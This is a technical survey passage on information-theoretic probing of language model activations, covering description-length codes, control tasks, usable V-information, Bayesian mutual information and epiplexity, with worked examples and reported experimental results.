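Writing out every weight to a fixed precision would waste bits, because the exact value of most weights hardly matters. Voita and Titov therefore used a variational code, which replaces each weight with a probability distribution over its possible values. Let β be the distribution over all the weights after training, and α a prior distribution that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The length is

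L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)

where E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe. A weight that can vary widely without harm can keep a distribution close to the prior and costs almost nothing, while a weight that has to be exact costs many bits. Training minimizes the whole sum, so the probe keeps precise weights only where they save more bits on the tags than they cost.

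The online code avoids transmitting the probe at all. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a random seed and a training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ tags with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per tag when there are K tags. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the trained probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end:

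L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θⱼ(tags in block j + 1 | their activations)

The sum runs over the blocks after the first, and θⱼ is the set of weights after training on blocks 1 to j. If a probe predicts well after a few examples, the later blocks take fewer bits to send. Voita and Titov sent the first 0.1 percent of the data as one block and then roughly doubled the amount sent at each step.

A 16-word text in which the words A, B, C and D repeat in order is enough to show the arithmetic. The blocks end after words 2, 4, 8 and 16. A and C are nouns, B and D are verbs, and one number in the activation is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. One learner predicts the label only from the sign of that number. After k examples that fit this rule, it gives probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) to the label the rule predicts. Another learner ignores the sign and treats each word separately, using the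 same formula with k as the number of times it has seen that word.

| Words sent | Sign learner: probability of correct label | Bits | Lookup learner: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 3/4 | 0.83 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 5/6 | 1.05 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| 9–16 | 9/10 | 1.22 | 3/4 | 3.32 |
| Total | | 5.10 | | 9.66 |

A uniform code would take 16 bits. After training on all 16 words, both learners label every further occurrence correctly, so they have the same accuracy. If coin tosses had decided the four words' labels, as in a control task, the sign would generally not help, and the lookup learner's 9.66-bit code would be the shorter one.

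### ELMo in kilobits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, which has about 950,000 training words, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings. Accuracies are percentages and code lengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
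|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags were 97.5 and 91.9 percent, but the variational codes took 85 and 470 kilobits, or roughly 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word. A uniform code would need over 5,000 kilobits, so even the random tags compress well once the probe has memorized the common words. The variational method also removes units that save fewer bits than it takes to describe them. It left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

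On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the code for the random tags was over 100 kilobits longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probes of different sizes and depths. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags for all ten. Code length also varied less across random seeds. Accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 with one seed and lower with another, while the layers' code lengths remained clearly different.

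Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2, while selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. These rankings are compatible because the part-of-speech tags and the random control tags both take more bits to encode from layer 2, and the increase is larger for the random tags. Layer 2 therefore makes part of speech harder to learn in absolute terms, but easier relative to memorizing a random tag for each word. Which layer is better depends on whether a researcher cares about absolute or relative difficulty.

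On a larger corpus, Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights above them. For part of speech, the probes on layer 1 were 97.8 percent accurate with trained weights and 95.7 percent with random ones. The online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, compared with 462 for the embeddings alone. Even the random layers shortened the code considerably, because they mixed in information from neighboring words. The trained network gave the shorter code in nearly every comparison across the seven tasks and both codes. The exception was coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8, while the online code was shorter for the trained one, at 55 kilobits against 65. The two codes usually agree, but a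 small difference in only one of them is weak evidence.

### The cost of learning

Each code's length is the cross-entropy of the finished probe plus a term for learning it. In the variational code, this term is KL(β ‖ α), the number of bits needed to specify the probe. In the online code, it is the total length minus the length of the same labels encoded with the final probe. In the 16-word example, the sign learner trained on all the words could encode their labels in 1.32 bits, so learning accounted for 3.78 of its 5.10 bits.

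Voita and Titov interpret this difference as the description length of the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that the usual argument for this interpretation was only heuristic, because every bit in an online code encodes a label and none encodes a weight. The receiver still ends up with the trained weights, so the message must contain information about them. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, given the range of weights that the training procedure tends to produce. This supports treating the difference as an upper bound on the model's description length for probes that make almost no errors on their training data, but leaves open what it means for probes that make many.

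A description length also depends on the amount of data. Suppose that learning from one layer takes 10,000 bits and each word then takes 0.10 bits, while learning from another layer takes 40,000 bits but each word then takes only 0.05 bits. The first layer gives the shorter code up to 600,000 words, and the second does beyond that. With unlimited data, the bits used for learning become negligible per word, and only the final cross-entropy matters. A researcher comparing how well the two layers encode a property can thus get opposite answers from a small corpus and a large one.

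Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, isolate the learning part by subtracting the final model's expected cost on new data:

excess description length = L_online − n × (test loss of the final model)

Here n is the number of training examples. If every example has its own random label, the excess is near zero, because nothing in the training labels helps with new examples. With Hewitt and Liang's control labels, the excess should be substantial, because words recur and a probe that has learned each word's label predicts the labels in new text better. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study how fine-tuning changes language models, and they stress that it depends on the training algorithm and describes predictive compression, not meaning.

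Description length also depends on the prior and the learner. Voita and Titov's prior favored probes in which many units could be removed, so sparse probes took fewer bits to encode. Another prior would give the same weights a different code length. In the 16-word example, the same noun and verb labels took 5.10 bits with one learner and 9.66 with the other. Voita and Titov concluded that researchers who use description length don't need to search for the right probe settings. Their rankings held across ten settings, but all ten were networks with one or two hidden layers. Hewitt and colleagues note that a researcher still has to choose a type of probe, and that penalizing complexity serves much the same purpose as restricting the probe. The 85-kilobit figure therefore depends on the corpus, prior and training procedure as well as on ELMo's activations.

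### Controls for current language models

Word-level control tasks are still used, but recent results show that their scores can mislead. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties on 19 training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two of the properties, a word's distance from its head and its depth in the syntax tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, and a linear probe can easily identify the word, so the random labels were easier to learn than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training.

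For many of the other properties, the control scores barely changed during training, so subtracting them only shifted the curve down. In five tasks about the frequencies of tokens and token sequences, Wang and colleagues had put different tokens or sequences in the training and test data. The control probe couldn't predict labels for items it had never seen, so its score fell below zero and selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that activations genuinely encode a property. These cases show that selectivity also depends on how much the real task relies on word identity and on how the researcher divides the data.

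In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part of speech in six languages and tested seven models. Selectivity was positive in every layer for all languages except Igbo, whose language family has little text in the models' training data. They couldn't use word-level labels for classifying whole news articles, and they saw no obvious way to extend the labels to names that span several words. For those tasks, they compared the models with untrained networks instead.

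Other researchers have replaced the word with whatever a probe might memorize in their own setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded activations while a model reasoned step by step. They inserted each one separately into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and noted whether the answer was correct. A linear probe then predicted from the activation alone whether inserting it would produce a correct answer. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 25 tasks, the score averaged 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

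Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might have detected only their position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two controls. The first gave every position a fixed random label, and control probes for Llama scored 0.62. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate, and the control probes scored 0.55. The second control is more informative, because a probe that used only position could do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar design for models that track the state of a sequence. It shuffled whole series of labels between sequences, and accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed within half a percentage point of what position alone would give.

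*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-level controls do not suit its character-counting task, because a probe could not get the answer from the token's identity alone. The paper relies on a small linear probe instead.

Many recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang but shuffle the labels across examples, which is a different test from their control tasks. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification on 13 models, and average accuracy fell to 0.332, from between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels. But even a probe that had memorized its entire training set would score about a third on new examples. Shuffling can expose a leak between training and test data, but it reveals little about the probe's capacity to memorize, because no item recurs with the same label.

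*Cosine Misleads* (2026) has a similar problem. It gave each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and found selectivity above 25 percentage points for all five of its trained models at one position in the input. Because each question has its own random label, the control score should be near chance, which makes selectivity little more than accuracy minus 25 percentage points. For several of those models, the probe's cross-entropy was higher than the entropy of the answers, so the estimated lower bound on mutual information was zero. These probes picked the right answer fairly often but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

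Shuffled labels also don't test whether simpler inputs would predict the real labels as well. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much text a model still had to write. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B did far worse with shuffled targets. But in the same setting, a regression on the prompt's length and words achieved about half the improvement over a constant guess that the probe achieved with real targets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly uses both shuffled labels and a baseline given only the surface text.

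Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured how much of a probe's success one simple feature could explain. The probe predicted whether a model's code would be correct before the model wrote any of it, and scored 0.88 on the same scale as Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes. Prompt length alone scored 0.66. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from each number in the activation, the probe still scored 0.84. Conditional probing has a similar purpose, but it gives the baseline to the probe instead of removing it from the activations. Neither method rules out other shallow features that the researcher has not included.

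Description length is also still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used it to evaluate explanations of how models use the text they are given. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined the online code with a control task to probe Chronos, a model of time series. By its criterion, a selective probe should compress the real labels but do no better than a uniform code on the control labels. This is reasonable when the control labels have no pattern, but Voita and Titov's random tags had one, and their probe compressed them about elevenfold.

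## Usable information and the limited observer

Description length counts what a probe has to learn, so it depends on the amount of training data. Usable information leaves out the learning and measures how much activations would improve the predictions of an observer who can use only certain prediction rules but has already found the best of them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined this measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* and called it predictive V-information, where V is the set of rules. Because the measure depends on V, the same activations can hold a lot of usable information for one observer and none for another.

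### The rules an observer may use

A prediction rule f takes an activation r and returns a probability f[r](t) for every tag t. It also returns probabilities f[∅](t) for an empty input ∅, since the observer must be able to guess without an activation. A set V of such rules is a predictive family if it meets a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. Whenever some rule in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a rule that outputs P for every input. This lets the observer ignore the activation. Linear probes meet the condition because setting the weight matrix A to zero leaves only b, so the prediction is the same for every input.

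The V-entropy of the tag is the lowest average surprisal that the rules in V allow without the activation, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest they allow with it:

H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](t)]

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](t)]

Here E is the average over tags and activations as they actually occur, and inf is the greatest lower bound over all the rules in V, which the rules may approach without reaching. Usable information is the difference:

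I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible rule, the best one gives the true probabilities and usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the conditional V-entropy is the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. Subtracting a linear probe's cross-entropy from the entropy of the tags therefore estimates usable information for a linear observer. The same subtraction gives a lower bound on mutual information. Any shortfall due to the probe's linearity is an error in estimating mutual information, but usable information is meant to reflect it.

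Optional ignorance guarantees that usable information is never negative, because an observer with the activation can always ignore it and make the best guess available without it. It also makes usable information zero when the activation and the tag are independent. An observer without the activation can use any distribution that a rule outputs for a given activation and, under independence, will do equally well on average.

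For a probe that predicts tags, H_V(T) equals the entropy H(T), since b can match the frequencies of the tags. Usable information then can't exceed mutual information, and it can only grow as V grows. This doesn't hold for every family. Suppose that a quantity is always very close to either 10 or −10, with equal probability, and that the activation gives only its sign. The mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose also that an observer makes linear predictions and always assumes a Gaussian error with a variance of one half. Xu and colleagues showed that usable information is then R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, multiplied by the quantity's variance. In this example that is about 100 in units of the natural logarithm, or 144 bits. It is so large because, without the activation, the observer's best guess is 0, which is wrong by about 10 every time, and an error of that size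 is extremely unlikely under the assumed Gaussian.

### Encryption

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with a message encrypted by RSA, a common public-key method. Encryption leaves mutual information unchanged, so the encrypted text carries as many bits as the plain text about any property of the message, such as whether it is friendly or hostile. But if V is a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text X is practically useless for predicting the property Y, and decrypting it helps a great deal. With t for the decryption,

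I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

The data processing inequality rules out any such increase for mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe the increase in usable information as something computation creates. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say instead, in *Data Checklist*, that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description seems better, because applying a rule from V to the decrypted text gives the same predictions as applying a longer rule that decrypts first to the encrypted text. The increase is therefore exactly what the observer would gain from adding a decryption step to every rule in V. Similarly, the early layers of a neural network perform part of the computation that a probe on the input would have to perform itself.

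Usable information is also asymmetric, unlike mutual information, which is the same in both directions. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. Modern cryptography assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If so, an observer limited to reasonably fast computation can get far more usable information about such a function's output from its input than about its input from its output.

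### Two bits and their exclusive-or

The definition allows an exact calculation for a two-number activation like the earlier one on which a linear probe failed. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and let the property be present when exactly one of them is 1 (their exclusive-or). The mutual information between the activation and the property is again 1 bit.

A logistic probe, the two-label form of a linear probe, computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and gives the property a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Writing z₀₁ for the score when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and so on, the four possible scores satisfy

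z₀₀ + z₁₁ = z₀₁ + z₁₀

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Let m be half of this sum. When the property is absent, in cases 00 and 11, the probe's surprisal in natural units is ln(1 + e^z). When it is present, the surprisal is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both functions are convex, meaning that they curve upward, so the average surprisal over two scores is at least the surprisal at the average score, which is m for both pairs. Therefore

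average surprisal ≥ ½ ln(1 + e^m) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) ≥ ln 2

The last step holds because the middle expression is smallest when m = 0. Since ln 2 nats is 1 bit, no logistic probe can do better than guessing, and the usable information is therefore zero.

Now suppose the next layer has two ReLU units, u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The combination u − 2v equals 1 when exactly one of the original numbers is 1, and 0 otherwise. A logistic probe on the new layer can use the score w(u − 2v − ½). At w = 10 its cross-entropy is about 0.01 bits, and this approaches zero as w increases. The usable information in the new layer is therefore 1 bit, up from 0, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

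The probe cannot recover the full bit with any finite weight. If a penalty on large weights kept w at 2, it would recover only 0.55 bits. Such penalties are standard in probing, and they help define V just as the choice of a linear probe does.

### What a sample guarantees

A researcher has only a sample of N activations and labels. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error. If B is the largest size that the logarithm of any probability in the family can have, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

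| I_V − estimate | ≤ 4 × complexity of V + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

with both sides in natural units. The complexity is a standard quantity, Rademacher complexity, that measures how well the rules in V can fit random noise in a sample of size N. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. As an example of the other term, suppose that no rule in V gives a label a probability below 0.01. With 100,000 words and 95 percent confidence, the term comes to about 0.11 bits, and four times as many words would halve it.

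Estimating usable information doesn't require the enormous samples that a guaranteed bound on mutual information can require, because its guarantee covers only the rules in V. A better rule outside V might find more information. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has found the best rule in V for the sample. This is realistic for linear probes, but Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training may not find the best rule in families as large as language models. In practice, an estimate can even fall slightly below zero, so Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as no information.

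### Single cases

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single cases. Let g be the best rule without the input and g′ the best rule with it. The pointwise V-information of an input x about its label y is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ ( g′[x](y) / g[∅](y) )

This is the same log ratio as singular mutual information, but it uses the probabilities given by the best available rules instead of the true probabilities. Its average over all cases is the usable information. To estimate it, Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune a language model twice, once on the inputs with their labels and once on the labels with an empty input. They then compare the probabilities the two versions give to the correct label in new cases.

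A single value can be negative even though the average can't, and one reason is bad luck. At even odds, a correct output from the 0.9 detector provides 0.85 bits. When the detector is wrong, the probability of the true answer falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the value is −2.32 bits. An observer would have done better to ignore the detector in that case, although following it gains 0.53 bits on average.

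A mistaken label can have the same effect. In a collection of sentences that linguists had labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, the lowest value was −4.6 bits, for "Wash you!", which was labeled unacceptable. Given the sentence, the fine-tuned model assigned that label about one twenty-fifth of the probability it assigned without the sentence. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the sentences with the lowest values were mislabeled, so the measure is useful for finding errors in a dataset.

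A negative value doesn't always mean a wrong prediction. If the input lowers the right label's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the value is −0.58 bits, but the observer still picks that label. The values also depend on the reference distribution, the population that the cases come from. "That was great!" can have one value among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews, because g and g′ are the best rules for a whole population, not for a single case. Averaging the pointwise values over part of a dataset therefore doesn't give the usable information for that part, where other rules might be best.

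### An observer who has seen only so much

The observer in all these definitions somehow knows the best rule in V. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limited the observer's knowledge instead. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior distribution over the parameters θ of its prediction rule and updates it on a set d_N of N labeled examples. It then predicts by averaging over the parameters, weighted by how plausible they are given the examples. Bayesian mutual information is

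I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Each term on the right is a cross-entropy, so it averages the agent's surprisal over cases as they actually occur. Some earlier definitions in cognitive science averaged it according to the agent's own beliefs instead. The difference matters when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose that two fair bits are independent, so their mutual information is zero, but the agent thinks that they match two thirds of the time. According to the agent's beliefs, seeing one gives it 0.08 bits of information about the other, but its predictions in fact get worse by 0.08 bits.

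Suppose that an agent knows the property is present half the time, but does not know the 0.9 detector's accuracy and starts with a uniform prior over it. After seeing the detector be right in k of N cases, the agent expects it to be right on the next case with probability (k + 1)/(N + 2).

| Cases seen | Probability the agent gives to the detector being right | Bayesian mutual information |
|---|---|---|
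| None | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1, detector wrong | 0.33 | −0.48 bits |
| 1, detector right | 0.67 | 0.32 bits |
| 10, detector right in 9 | 0.83 | 0.50 bits |
| 100, detector right in 90 | 0.89 | 0.53 bits |

The mutual information stays at 0.53 bits, and the usable information does too for an observer who can place any fixed degree of trust in the detector. Only Bayesian mutual information changes with what the agent has seen, and one misleading case is enough to make it negative.

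Processing can help such an agent even if it has no limit on computation. In the exclusive-or example, an agent could keep a separate belief about each of the four patterns of x₁ and x₂, starting with a uniform prior for each. After one example of every pattern, it would give the correct label a probability of 2/3 and get 0.42 bits of information. If the agent reads the exclusive-or itself, the same four examples show it each of the two values twice, so the probability rises to 3/4 and the information to 0.58 bits. An observer who already knew the best rule for the four patterns would get 1 bit either way.

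Under standard conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches the true mutual information as data accumulate if the agent considered the true distribution possible. Otherwise, it approaches the usable information for the family of rules the agent considered. Description length is closely related. The online code adds up an agent's cross-entropy over every example as it learns, so it keeps getting longer with more data, whereas Bayesian mutual information compares cross-entropies at one point in learning and approaches a limit.

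Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes in four languages on samples ranging from a single word to a whole annotated corpus. They compared activations from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, with fastText vectors and with random vectors that were fixed for each word. The random vectors gave far less information about part of speech in small samples, but in English they slowly approached the level of fastText, as the theory predicts, since both identify the word. Also in English, probes needed less data to extract information from ALBERT's activations than from those of BERT or RoBERTa. With very little data on dependency labels, activations from BERT and its relatives gave negative information, while fastText vectors gave positive information.

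The negative result calls for some caution because part of the loss may come from an approximation and not from the activations. Calculating a true Bayesian agent's predictions was too difficult, so the researchers used the single most plausible setting of the weights, which amounts to an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights. Such a probe overfits small samples more easily than an agent that averages over all plausible settings.

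### Choosing the observer

Neither framework determines which observer a researcher should use. For judging how hard a dataset is, Ethayarajh and colleagues see no need to try simpler model families when a larger one contains them, since the task is at least as easy for the larger family. In probing, following that advice to ever larger families leads back to mutual information, which is the same for every layer that keeps different texts distinct. Usable information turns the dispute over simple and complex probes into a dispute about V. This is progress because V is explicit, but a researcher still needs a reason for choosing a particular V.

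Researchers usually choose a linear observer because a language model's output layer is itself a linear map followed by softmax. Peng and Nuchged (2026) gave this reason in *Represented but Ignored* for using linear probes on language models that accept speech. They played the models recordings of the same words in different tones of voice. Where the models' late layers clearly distinguished four emotions, the usable information was between 1.49 and 1.75 bits out of a possible 2. For telling a question from a statement by intonation, it was only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of 1. Yet the models' own output layer, applied to the same activations, ranked a random question above a random statement 81 to 83 percent of the time. Peng and Nuchged treat this as a divergence between the two measures, but the gap is smaller than it looks, because if the scores for questions and statements followed bell curves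 of equal width, a ranking accuracy of 82 percent would correspond to only about a quarter of a bit.

The output layer reads only the last set of activations. Earlier activations go to other components, and Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2022 that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. They called this the architectural bottleneck principle. When the component is the output layer, the principle recommends a linear probe. For syntax they chose an attention head, because attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. A head gives each pair of words a weight,

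w_ij = softmax over j of (K r_i)ᵀ(Q r_j)

where r_i and r_j are the activations of the two words and K and Q are matrices of learned weights. The probe trains a new K and Q. It takes the probability of a syntax tree to be the product of the weights on the tree's links, divided by the total of such products over all possible trees.

From BERT's seventh layer, this probe extracted 28.0 of the estimated 31.2 bits that an English sentence carries about its tree. The best layers of ALBERT and RoBERTa gave 27.7 and 25.5 bits. The best result was only 23 bits when the researchers required K and Q to be the same. Some earlier syntax probes had in effect imposed the same constraint, so they had probably underestimated what an attention head could extract. The probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network.

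The family V in this experiment contains every possible setting of K and Q, whereas BERT has only the settings it learned. The 28.0 bits are therefore what a head of this shape could extract if it were trained on annotated sentences. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own heads into the same formula, none produced anything much like a syntax tree. They left open whether BERT uses the information in some other way, for example by spreading it over several heads.

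BERT's actual head is not a predictive family, because it is a single fixed rule with no way of ignoring its input. If it were the observer, usable information could be negative, and a head that served some other purpose could score far below zero on syntax.

All the later layers together are another possible observer, and they pose the same difficulty if their weights are fixed. If a researcher retrains them, they can usually extract more than a linear probe, as Choi and colleagues found for a speech model, but the estimate also moves closer to mutual information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares what later layers can act on with what probes can read. In ten cases, adding a vector to a model's early activations made it perform a task, although applying the output layer directly to those early activations did not reveal the answer. A two-layer probe found the answer in five cases,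 and no decoder in the study found it in the other five. But the probes read activations without the added vector, so in those other five cases the answer may have been absent, and the later layers may have computed it only after the vector specified the task.

The choice of observer can also reverse a conclusion. Diffusion models for human motion start from random noise and remove it step by step, estimating the finished motion at each step. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, set out to show that the layers of such models encode physics that this estimate does not yet reflect. One fifth of the way through the process, a linear probe on the best layer of one model explained 84 percent of the variance in the finished motion's balance, and a linear probe on the estimate explained 72 percent. But the model computes the estimate from that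 layer's activations and the noisy input. When Ghorbani used the same range of linear and nonlinear probes on both and tuned them equally, the estimate explained 89 percent and the layer 86 percent, and adding the layer to the estimate did not improve the result.

For a linear observer, the layer holds more usable information about balance than the estimate does. But a more flexible observer can get the same information from the estimate, so this doesn't show that the model has information its estimate lacks. Ghorbani found one clear exception, the rate at which jumping bodies fall. Early in the process, the layers raised the share of variance explained in this rate by about 8 percentage points, and the advantage faded as the estimate improved.

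Observers can also differ outside neural networks. Frey and Ethayarajh studied product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, before and after the release of ChatGPT. With fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B as the observer, the later listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about which products an AI agent would select. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use. The observer isn't the only difference between the two results, because the decisions being predicted were the AI agent's in one and the human participants' in the other.

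### Structure without a target property

All of these measures start with a property that a researcher has chosen, such as part of speech. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a limited observer can find in data when nobody has named a property in advance. Their observer can use any computer program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. For a random dataset X, the best program P* is the one that minimizes

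|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is a two-part description length, like transmitting a probe's weights and then the tags, but with a limit on running time. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the randomness that remains for an observer with that much time.

A pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random, shows why time-bounded entropy and epiplexity need separating. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure and the observer can run only reasonably fast programs, the output's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks like noise to the observer, is close to its full length. Its epiplexity,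 the structure the observer can learn, is close to constant.

They also trained language models to predict the behavior of cellular automata, rows of on-or-off cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row determines the final row, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the starting row is zero under every rule. Under rule 15, the models soon learned to predict the result, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was negligible. Under rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, the models kept improving throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

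A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. Researchers subtract this same area from the length of an online code to remove the bits due to learning. Finzi and colleagues also developed a more rigorous estimate, in which a student model learns from data generated by a teacher model. The rough estimate is typically several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more reliable than the number of bits.

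Usable information has no equivalent of epiplexity, because V-entropy, like time-bounded entropy, measures only what remains unpredictable. Finzi and colleagues add that V restricts what an observer can compute when making a prediction, but not the work of finding the rule. Their own definition always counts that work, either as program length, if the program contains a trained network's weights, or as running time, if the program does the training itself.

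Epiplexity also has a conditional version, for predicting one thing from another. For predicting tags from activations, it would be the length of the best probe that runs within the time limit, and a lower value would be better. In the exclusive-or example, the probe gets shorter once a layer has done the computation. A fixed table of truly random word labels, as in a control task, would have high epiplexity in a corpus long enough to make storing the table worthwhile. The table would thus count as structure, even though it has nothing to do with language.

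Finzi and colleagues accept that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance to any task. They trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. The games with the final position first had higher epiplexity, probably because a model must work out how the position arose. After further training, models that had learned from these games were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

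## Which theory of information each measurement implements

Scarantino points out that Shannon's mutual information is a weighted average of his own measure, singular mutual information. He does not discuss probes, and the researchers who defined usable information and the other probing measures do not discuss natural information. Apart from the link he draws, any pairing of a probing measure with a philosophical theory is therefore an inference from the definitions.

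### Averages, vectors and background data

Scarantino's identity applies to probing if the background data include how often every activation goes with every tag. The average of his measure then equals the mutual information. The condition is needed because p(t | r) in mutual-information probing is a frequency, how often the activation r goes with the tag t in some body of text. Scarantino's probabilities are the degrees of belief that a signal and some background data make rational, so frequencies affect them only if the data include those frequencies. Nobody knows these frequencies for a language model, but he allows background data that nobody knows. Isaac doesn't need this condition, because he usually treats probabilities as long-run frequencies. Dretske's theory describes the extreme case where the conditional entropy is zero, so that every activation makes its tag certain, as his definition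 requires.

The average doesn't show what individual activations indicate, but a probe's output partly does. Skyrms's vector can be estimated by dividing the probe's probability for each tag by the tag's base rate and taking the logarithm. Suppose that 30 percent of the words in a corpus are nouns and 15 percent are verbs. For "duck" in "They saw her duck", a probe gives 0.60 to noun, 0.39 to verb and 0.01 to all other tags combined. The vector's entries are 1.00 bit for noun, 1.38 for verb and −5.78 for the rest. Noun is the more probable tag, but the activation has raised the probability of verb by a larger factor. Scarantino includes both facts in a signal's content, and both can be calculated from the probe's output and the base rates.

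Such an estimate can be poor even when the probe's score is good. Each entry is off by log₂ [q(t | r) / p(t | r)]. If the correct probability for the other tags were 0.01 and the probe gave them 0.001, their entry would be 3.3 bits too low. But the probe's expected cross-entropy on this activation would rise by about 0.02 bits, because those tags rarely occur.

Conditional probing, which gives the baseline to both probes, corresponds to a change of background data. Dretske's shell game, in which a nut is under one of four shells, shows why this differs from subtracting one score from another. The original players have seen that the first two shells are empty. When the third turns out empty, the probability that the nut is under the fourth rises from 1/2 to 1 for them, which is 1 bit on Scarantino's measure. For a newcomer who hasn't seen the first two shells, it rises from 1/4 to 1/3, or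 0.42 bits. The first two shells also carry 1 bit for someone who starts with no data, since they raise the probability from 1/4 to 1/2. Subtracting this baseline from the newcomer's 0.42 bits gives −0.58, as if the third shell made the nut less likely to be under the fourth. Conditioning on what the original players already knew gives the correct value of 1 bit.

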